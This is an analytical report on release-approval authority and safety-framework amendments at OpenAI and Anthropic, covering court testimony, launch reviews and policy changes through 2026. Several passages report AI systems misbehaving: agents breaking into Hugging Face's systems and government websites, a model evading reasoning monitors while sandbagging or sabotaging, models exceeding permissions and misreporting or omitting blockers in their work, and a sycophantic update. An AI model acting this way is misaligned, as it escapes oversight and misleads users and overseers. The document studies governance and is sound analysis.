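| Anthropic: the same, when comparison with competitors plays a major role | As above | Chief executive, RSO, board and LTBT | Not stated | Not stated | As above |
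| Anthropic: launch a model between Risk Reports | Not stated | RSO, for "relevant" decisions; chief executive's part not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's board presumably has the usual authority of a company board over its executives, though the RSP does not mention a power to reverse these decisions. OpenAI's advantage is that employees can learn directly from its framework who can overrule the chief executive.

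### Grading the documents

Legislators increasingly use safety frameworks to hold companies to account, and researchers have begun to grade these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

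An overall grade of this kind is a weak guide to whether responsibility for a release is clear. If all 65 criteria counted equally, each would be worth about 1.5% of the total, though the study's weights change the exact share. A company could do well by describing its tests and safeguards in detail, even if it had no rule for resolving a dispute between two approvers. The lack of that rule would lower the grade very little, but it could determine whether a dangerous model is released.

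Even a perfect mark for decision-making would cover only formal authority. A grader would need emails, minutes or interviews to find out who has real authority. A poor mark can also be misleading, because everyone in a small company may know that the chief scientist decides even though nobody has written it down.

Grades go out of date quickly too. When the study appeared in December 2025, version 2.2 of the RSP was in force. Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in version 3.0 in February 2026 and had issued four more versions by July. Readers can learn little from a grade for the earlier policy about the procedure that Anthropic's chief executive and RSO now follow.

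In August 2026 OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that it was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds. At the end of September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment, so they did not clarify who approves a release.

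### The first release at OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, while the rewriting was still under way. It was the company's first model to reach a Critical threshold, the one for hacking ability.

Two days before the release, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first.

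OpenAI had substantial evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During a test of their hacking skills in July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI built a test based on that incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

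Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI checks for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in this reasoning. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI noted that Astra was better behaved overall and that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to avoid detection.

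Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designated person, acting on the SAG's advice, weighed these findings against each other and accepted the residual risk. In its two announcements, OpenAI wrote only that "we" believed the safeguards were sufficient. It did not name the approver or report what the SAG had recommended.

Outsiders also can't easily tell what standard the approver applied. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave detailed examples of safeguards for models at the High threshold but none for models at the Critical threshold. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but as of its August 18 announcement, it was still planning the update. The company may well have written an internal Critical standard. Without a published one, however, outsiders cannot determine whether Astra met requirements that existed before the launch or ones that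 OpenAI developed while preparing for it.

None of this suggests that confusion affected the date, since OpenAI described a deliberate delay followed by a deliberate release. The missing information matters because a company could have published the same two announcements whether one person had carefully followed the framework or nobody was quite sure who had approved the launch.

### The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra

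Less than four weeks later, on September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. The Wall Street Journal broke the story. The company had intended to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

The model had failed in two respects during internal testing. It sometimes went beyond what a user had asked for and took actions without permission. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about its own work. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reported that it sometimes gave a false impression of whether it had completed a task. The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI had to balance the model's increased persistence against its unauthorised behaviour.

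Most of the public explanation came from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quoted Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work. Jain added that anything to do with safety and alignment involved a trade-off.

The Associated Press reported that the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers but did not identify them or say whom they told. Who made the decision is not public either. Jain explained it and may have made it, since the chief executive can designate someone to decide on launches. Sam Altman, the chief executive, may equally have made it on advice from Jain or the SAG. OpenAI wrote on November 18, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that such determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and that the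 SSC oversees them, but it did not say who was involved in this one.

It is just as unclear which rule the decision was based on. The Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A coding assistant that exaggerates how much work it has done does far less harm than that. But the framework also requires safeguards against models that act against their developers' wishes, once those models are capable enough at hacking. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as skilled at hacking as its predecessor, a tendency to exceed its permissions could have counted against it under that rule. Jain's "bar" may instead have been a separate standard for product quality and behaviour, with its own approver.

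Its successor reached customers in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, though extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI therefore held back one model partly because of how it reported on its work and released the next with a milder-sounding weakness of the same general kind. The first model's faults may have been much worse, but OpenAI has not published how serious such a weakness must be to make a model unacceptable for release.

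On the available evidence, the hold was deliberate. OpenAI had test results, gave reasons that matched them and acted before the planned launch. None of the reports describes staff being unsure whose decision it was, or a review stalling because two teams were waiting for each other. The warning also seems to have reached someone with the power to act on it.

Almost all the evidence comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to publicise its caution that week. It had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Altman was calling for the whole industry to slow down. The Associated Press noted that AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day. These circumstances might have influenced the announcement, or even made the decision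 easier, but the decision would still have been deliberate.

Nothing suggests that confusion changed the date, so the case fails the second part of the test for unclear responsibility. The first part, whether OpenAI's staff knew in September who had the final say, remains open. Settling it would require the SAG's recommendation, if there was one, and the name of the person who received it.

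## Disputes over whether a launch needed review and who could hold it

Before it set up the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI reviewed its most capable models through a body it ran jointly with Microsoft. People who dealt with that body have since disagreed, some of them under oath, about which launches it had to approve. Much of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and others of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. The lawyers had more reason to pick episodes that made Altman look dishonest than to find out whether the company's rules were confusing.

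### The board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing power and built products on its models, including a chatbot for the Bing search engine. The two companies reviewed new models together through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the DSB's processes dated to 2021, before any law required such reviews. The companies had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one went to the DSB before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment would include adding an OpenAI model to Bing.

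For each review, staff documented how the companies had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. The DSB also considered what the model proved capable of. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product, because at that stage it could add safeguards and measure whether they worked. By late 2023 the DSB had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

Microsoft did not name the DSB's members, publish the thresholds, or explain what happened if the two companies disagreed. It also did not say whether the DSB could block a launch or only advise against one. Insiders may have known these details. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said in a deposition played at the trial that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). She also compared building AI models to alchemy, since nobody had a settled way of testing whether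 one was safe.

### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some of his colleagues believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the DSB's approval. He also said that the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

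Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft denied it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" approved it. Shaw's mention of a predecessor is odd because Microsoft had dated the DSB's processes to 2021, though the companies may have renamed or reorganised the board.

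Microsoft later withdrew the denial. It told the New York Times that a small test had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the DSB had not reviewed the test beforehand.

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed. OpenAI's lawyers responded partly by comparing OpenAI with Musk's own company, xAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reported that they got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Her opinion may well be right, but it has no bearing on whether Microsoft skipped a review.

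People in India used the model before the DSB had reviewed it. The reason is much less certain. Microsoft's staff may have thought that a small test in one country was not a release, in which case the companies disagreed about whether the rule applied. They may have thought that Microsoft alone decided what went into Bing, in which case both companies believed they had authority over the same launch. Or they may have known that they needed approval and gone ahead without it, which would have broken a clear rule.

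Messages from 2022 in which someone at Microsoft asked whether the DSB had to approve the test would help to distinguish these explanations. Without such evidence, unclear responsibility is only a possible cause. The DSB's reported inaction afterwards is also inconclusive, because its members may have doubted that they could halt a Microsoft product or may have judged the model safe enough to leave running.

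### Three features and one approval

OpenAI's directors also received incomplete information about reviews. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives an example, summarising an excerpt from a book about the company by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. By its account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors about the test in India.

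Hagey's account is based on interviews with insiders, not sworn testimony. Toner has publicly made the broader accusation that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes on multiple occasions. Neither account proves that Altman knew the statement about the three features was wrong. He could have heard that the features were "going through review" and carelessly reported that they had completed it.

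OpenAI's reply to Toner was about why the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the dismissal, cited an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. TechCrunch counted the Indian deployment among the red flags that led to the dismissal. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but even if WilmerHale was right about the directors' motives, it could still be true that the DSB approved only one of the three features.

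If Hagey's account is correct, there was little doubt about whose approval the features needed. Altman named the DSB, and Toner also referred to it when she checked. The directors were wrong about whether the DSB had given its approval, and they were relying on the person whose launches they were supposed to oversee. Fama and Jensen's argument for separating monitoring from management applies here, since a director who believes that all three reviews are finished has no reason to ask about the two that are not.

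The account doesn't establish that OpenAI launched the other two features without approval, or that Toner's discovery delayed them. It is therefore evidence of weak oversight, but it doesn't show that any launch date changed.

### The claimed legal exemption

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, gave the most direct evidence of a dispute over whether a model needed review. In a video deposition shown in court on May 6, 2026, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) reported that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

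Murati based this on her own check with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, who was in a position to know what the legal department had decided. She testified that Kwon's account did not match Altman's. She then sent the model through the DSB's review.

The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. The evidence comes from another court record, an October 2025 deposition of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors before they dismissed Altman. One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the DSB. An OpenAI lawyer who questioned Sutskever about that section called it "the Turbo matter" and asked about GPT-4 Turbo.

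Sutskever did not witness the episode himself. He testified that the screenshots in that section of the memo had come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the episode. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. When asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he said he had thought he knew at the time, but only second-hand. He added that the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo and the deposition therefore amount to one first-hand account, Murati's, which she gave under oath and supported with messages.

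Murati's account also calls for some caution. Field (2026) judged in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that the documents Murati produced mostly confused her own story. Murati also described her criticism of Altman as entirely about management, and complained that he had made her job harder. That grievance might have led her to remember a muddled conversation as a dishonest one.

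OpenAI's lawyer challenged the accusation by asking Sutskever what he actually knew, and his answers suggest that the directors had received it without much checking. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that the company's wider defence was that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor. That defence concerns Musk's motives and does not answer Murati's claim. In Axios's and Bloomberg Government's coverage, Altman's testimony was largely about Musk's wish to control OpenAI and whether each man could be trusted. Neither outlet reported a specific reply from Altman about the exemption.

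If Murati remembered the conversation accurately, Altman may have lied to evade a rule that everyone understood. He may instead have misunderstood Kwon, perhaps because Kwon said that no law required the review and Altman heard that nothing required it. Or Kwon may have given two people different impressions. In the last two cases, the senior staff would have been unsure whether an updated version of an approved model counted as a new one, as in the earlier imagined case of a retrained model that product staff called an update.

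Murati took Altman's claim seriously enough to check it with Kwon. If OpenAI had clearly established that only the DSB could exempt a model, the legal department's opinion would not have mattered, and Murati could have asked Altman for the DSB's decision instead of asking Kwon for his recollection. Her seniority also helped, because she could question the chief executive's account and send a model to review on her own initiative. An engineer who heard the same thing from Altman might well have believed it without checking.

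This is the best evidence from the period of a dispute about whether a review rule applied. Two senior people disagreed before the launch, which partly meets the first condition for blaming unclear responsibility. The second condition is that the confusion changed the launch date, which nobody has shown. Murati's intervention prevented a launch without review. The review may have taken some time, but neither deposition established that it delayed the model.

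### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced this arrangement with its own Preparedness Framework. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported on December 18 that the new guidelines let the company's directors hold back a model even if its leaders had judged it safe. GPT-4o, which could respond to speech and images as well as text, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework. Nobody seems to have disputed that GPT-4o needed review. The question was whether a review could still stop the launch once OpenAI's leaders had set a date.

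Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI timed its May 2024 demonstration to upstage Google, which was to present new features for its own chatbot later that week. Three people told the Washington Post, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the date. One of them said that managers had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

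The testers compressed their evaluations into a week, despite complaints from employees. A separate report in Fortune (2024) said the evaluations took nine days. The two sources may have counted different things as testing, but either period is short for a first attempt at a new procedure.

A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a more favourable account. He had realised in April that time would be tight and had spoken to the company's leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team then rehearsed the evaluations and booked human testers in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the team had the model. The team also warned the SAG that it would have limited time to review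 the results.

The fallback plan was quite a good idea. With it, a tester who got a worrying result on the last day would have had to ask the company only to use an older version of the same product, rather than to cancel a public event it had timed to compete with Google. As in Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior who loses something by stopping a project, people are more likely to use a power to stop something if they lose little by using it.

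However, the plan, as the team member described it, covered alarming results but not incomplete testing. For example, it did not cover a case in which the team had found nothing alarming by the sixth day but had finished only half of its biology tests. It is also unclear from his account who would have judged whether a result was alarming. A tester, the SAG and Murati could have disagreed about how bad it had to be.

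In the end the question did not arise. The team member said a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he accepted that they had been "squeezed". OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had initially held back some audio and visual features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. The critics had mostly expected the model to pass.

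The episode is therefore better evidence of haste than of unclear responsibility. Staff knew that leaders had set the date, that the preparedness team ran the tests and that the SAG advised on the results. The directors had the formal power to hold the model. A review body with a few days to read the results has less real authority than its formal role suggests, but people can dislike that situation and still understand it. The launch may have come earlier than some staff thought sensible, but the model was reviewed first, and the Post's sources did not describe anyone trying and failing to stop it.

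### The update that flattered users

A year later, OpenAI reviewed another version of GPT-4o, released it on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas and could encourage a user's anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

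The update had done well in automated tests, and most users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI also had expert testers talk to each new model before launch, in what its staff called "vibe checks". Some testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured it.

The company then had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, it had seen enough complaints to change the model's instructions. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

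The testers had a right to advise, and somebody heard their advice and rejected it. OpenAI describes this as bad judgment and doesn't suggest that staff were confused about whose decision it was, but it doesn't say who made the decision. "We decided" could describe a product manager with clear authority or a meeting at which nobody objected strongly enough.

Even if everyone knew who could stop the launch, that power did not cover every concern. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mainly covered other dangers, such as the model helping a malicious user do harm. Testers who disliked the model's personality had no equivalent power. The Preparedness Framework would probably not have helped either. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had published a new version that stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left it to other company policies. The framework also exempts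 most retrained versions of less dangerous models from additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think their abilities have increased significantly.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to block launches over behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, even if the evidence was an expert's impression and the user trials looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try updates before release. It admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it had expected the change to be subtle.

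These changes would have given the doubtful testers a much better chance of blocking the April launch. But OpenAI did not specify who would decide whether a tester's impression was serious enough to block a launch. If the person who weighs the testers' doubts also wants to release the update, calling the doubts "blocking" may not change much. Better evidence or a stronger right to object might have prevented the early launch, and there is no sign that unclear responsibility caused it.

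### Who decides whether a model is covered

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a rule for the kind of dispute Murati described. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes "the final determination". Under this rule, the lawyers' opinion that a model is exempt would not settle the question. To reduce doubtful cases, the framework also lists examples of what it covers. One example is significant new features that make an earlier safety report out of date, which could include enhancements like the three Altman reportedly described. Another is AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if OpenAI uses them only internally.

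The rule works only if someone takes the question to the SAG, and OpenAI does not say whose job that is. If Altman had told Murati in 2025 that a model was exempt, and she had believed him, neither would have seen any ambiguity for the SAG to resolve. OpenAI could fix this simply by having the SAG confirm every exemption, even those that look obvious, but the SAG would then have to consider many trivial updates.

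The framework covers minor updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but staff can't know whether such an increase has happened until they test for it. The people who made the update may be the only ones in a position to suspect an increase, and they may also have a launch date to meet.

OpenAI hasn't specified whether a launch must wait while the SAG considers whether the framework covers it. Suppose a product team plans to release a retrained model on Friday, and an engineer asks the SAG on Wednesday whether the release is covered. If the SAG hasn't replied by Friday morning, the team could reasonably argue that no review is required yet, while the engineer could just as reasonably argue that nobody has established that review is unnecessary.

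It is also unclear whether the chief executive, who can reject the SAG's advice on safeguards, can overrule it on whether a model is covered. The chief executive might accept that a model is covered and approve the launch anyway, but the dispute would at least have led to a review.

The rule leaves unclear whether a partner's launch, such as Microsoft's test in India, counts as a deployment by OpenAI. It also doesn't cover models whose likely harms fall short of the framework's definition of severe. If the SAG had ruled on the flattering update in April 2025, it could have correctly found that the framework did not apply, and the testers would still have needed someone else who could hold the launch.

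## Changing the safety rules

Suppose an AI company has promised to protect its strongest models from theft by its own staff. Eight days before a launch, the security team reports that several senior engineers could still copy the new model. The company could postpone the launch for the two months it would take to build better controls, or it could narrow the promise so that it no longer covers theft by senior engineers.

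The meeting is much quicker, but changing a rule affects more than the model being launched. It determines what the company will require of every later model, including ones nobody has planned yet, even though the people at the meeting may be thinking only about the next eight days.

Companies tend to leave a faulty safety rule alone until a launch makes it urgent, because a launch has a date, a budget and staff who will complain if it slips, while fixing a rule usually has none of these. Late changes can also have an innocent cause. Companies write rules about dangerous abilities before any model has them, and may discover that the wording is poor only when a model gets close. The timing of a change may therefore not show whether a company is learning or bending its rules. It helps to know whether the change allowed the waiting model to be released, and whether the company could have made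 the same argument months earlier.

### Who can change Anthropic's policy

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The chief executive and the RSO normally approve Risk Reports themselves, but they need the board's approval to loosen the policy.

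It is unclear whether the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can propose a change alone. Anthropic names both as proposers, but also lists proposing updates among the RSO's own duties. If the RSO wanted a stricter rule and the chief executive didn't, the RSO might not be entitled to take it to the board. The existing rule would stay in force in the meantime, even if it was too weak.

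The LTBT has the right to advise on changes to the safety rules but not to block them. This is odd, because it must approve any Risk Report in which comparison with competitors plays a major role. The board could consult the LTBT, disregard its advice and delete the approval requirement. The directors would have reason to hesitate, since the LTBT elects a majority of them, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop an amendment.

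Anthropic must publish any new version of its safety rules on or before the day it takes effect. This prevents secret changes, but a change could still take effect on the morning of a product launch that benefits from it.

### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic records its amendments in a change log, which makes it possible to see how often the rules have changed and in what way.

| Version | In force from | Days since previous version | Main changes |
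|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | – | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 | Longer interval between tests; the board no longer approves tests in advance |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 | New thresholds; no more promise to define tests for the next safety level ahead of time |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite, introducing Risk Reports |
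| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | LTBT can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 | Second revision of the AI research threshold; fewer staff guaranteed unredacted Risk Reports |

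Five of the nine versions came out within 134 days in 2026. The changes both tightened and loosened the rules. Version 3.2 gave the LTBT more power over outside reviews. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted a public Risk Report, but it also narrowed the promised access to the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said it narrowed access because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive.

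The log leaves out some changes that matter. Since version 3.0, many of Anthropic's plans have been in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but not binding. Anthropic intends not to weaken goals merely because it missed them, but it doesn't specify who approves changes to the Roadmap. A safeguard could therefore arrive months late without anyone amending the RSP.

### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

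Version 2.2 is the change that looks most like the imagined meeting. It concerned AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The ASL-3 security standard already exempted Anthropic from protecting its models against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to extend this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. On May 22, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

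Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that people were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a technique for defeating a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that protecting against employees who could steal a model would not reduce the risk much, because there were few of them.

This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on anything discovered that May. Anthropic could have made the same change in version 2.1, published six weeks earlier. The most likely explanation for the timing is that preparing to launch under ASL-3 made staff read the standard closely, and they found that it required more than they thought necessary, or more than they could do by the launch.

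Anthropic has not said publicly whether its security would have satisfied the old wording. If it would have, the change made no difference to the launch, but otherwise the change spared Anthropic a choice between delaying Opus 4 and breaking its own rule. There is no sign that anyone was confused about who could amend the standard. Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones, so the board probably approved the change.

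### The 2026 rewrite

When Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, its models were also approaching the earlier RSP's AI R&D-4 threshold, which covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

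Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy. The current threshold for automated AI research is much higher. It is reached only when a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

The rewrite mostly changed the form of the safeguard that AI R&D-4 would have triggered, rather than removing it. Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Its Risk Reports now cover that risk, but a regular report doesn't force anyone to stop.

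*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Another is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

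Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite by arguing that one company might be unable to achieve its most demanding safeguards alone, and that if careful companies paused, careless ones would set the pace of development. It had considered defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It preferred to restructure the rules before its models reached those levels.

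Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause as the time approached when the promise would be most valuable and hardest to keep. Changing a rule early and in public is better than quietly reinterpreting it just before a launch, and the directors may have been right that the promise had become unrealistic. But employees and outsiders who relied on it still lost something, and they will have less reason to rely on the next promise.

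### Defining automated AI research

Anthropic has revised its new AI research threshold twice. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI abilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. That meaning is harder to satisfy because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

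Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, making the improvement 81-fold (9 × 9).

Version 3.4 dealt with a less obvious case, in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without the tools but stays at ninefold with them. AI is then responsible for much of the progress, but the overall rate has not changed. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, since the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate.

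These definitions affect who checks Anthropic's work. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and an outside reviewer must then examine any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers it. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay also apply only to highly capable models, so a higher threshold postpones both the outside review and the point at which those promises apply.

A critic could fairly complain that Anthropic keeps changing the conditions for its own supervision. The company said the April changes did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but in its change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. Still, nothing published links either revision to a particular launch. If Anthropic had wanted an easy way to avoid its commitments, it could also have kept the vague wording, because the RSO can interpret the policy without asking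 the board.

### Three days late

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It said that the definition of the interval was ambiguous and had contributed to the breach. In version 2.0 it clarified the definition and extended the limit to six months.

Anthropic didn't explain what was ambiguous. Perhaps some staff thought the tests only had to begin within three months, while others thought they had to be finished by then. The company also wrote that the extra days had let its teams get better test results, so the tests might have been late even under a clear rule. The case is good evidence that unclear wording can affect the timing of a safety measure, but the confusion was about a deadline, not about who had authority.

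The same review described a lapse that had more to do with authority. Anthropic had changed some of the tasks it used to test how well a model could act on its own. The policy had described the original tasks as placeholders, but on one reading it still required a formal amendment before they could be changed. If that reading is right, the staff who changed the tasks made a decision that belonged to the people who approve policy changes. Anthropic believed that the new tasks were better and that all of the lapses it found posed minimal risk. It did not report that the confusion had changed a launch date.

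Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. Flexible rules prevent technical breaches, but they also give more discretion to whoever interprets them. A six-month limit with a precise starting date would have solved the problem of the late tests without adding that discretion.

### Changing the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI amends its Preparedness Framework the same way it approves a launch. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designated person decides. The board can reverse the change afterwards but does not have to approve it beforehand.

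OpenAI's chief executive can therefore both approve a launch and change the standard for approving it. Since OpenAI doesn't let the SAG delay a decision, the chief executive could apparently amend the framework without waiting for its opinion. Responsibility is clearer than at Anthropic, but there is less to stop the chief executive from changing a rule to suit a launch.

OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year, so a review that changed nothing would keep the promise. Version 2 is dated April 15, 2025, so a review was due by April 2026. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any record of one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

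Version 2 of OpenAI's framework says "we expect to further update" it before any model reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not promise this update, set a date for it or name a person responsible for it.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. On August 18 it announced that it would revise the framework, but when it confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it still linked to version 2, published in April 2025. No newer version seems to have appeared by early December, so the update that OpenAI expected to make before reaching Critical is at least three months late.

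OpenAI has revised the framework on schedule before. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it was working on a new version to publish later that year, and it published version 2 about two months later. The August 2026 announcement included no target date and did not name anyone in charge.

OpenAI changed its practices faster than its written rules. After the Hugging Face incident and the August 7 finding, it required stronger isolation for risky research and more monitoring of Astra. It restarted its large training run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the reinforcement learning guidelines that OpenAI published a month later, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run of that kind.

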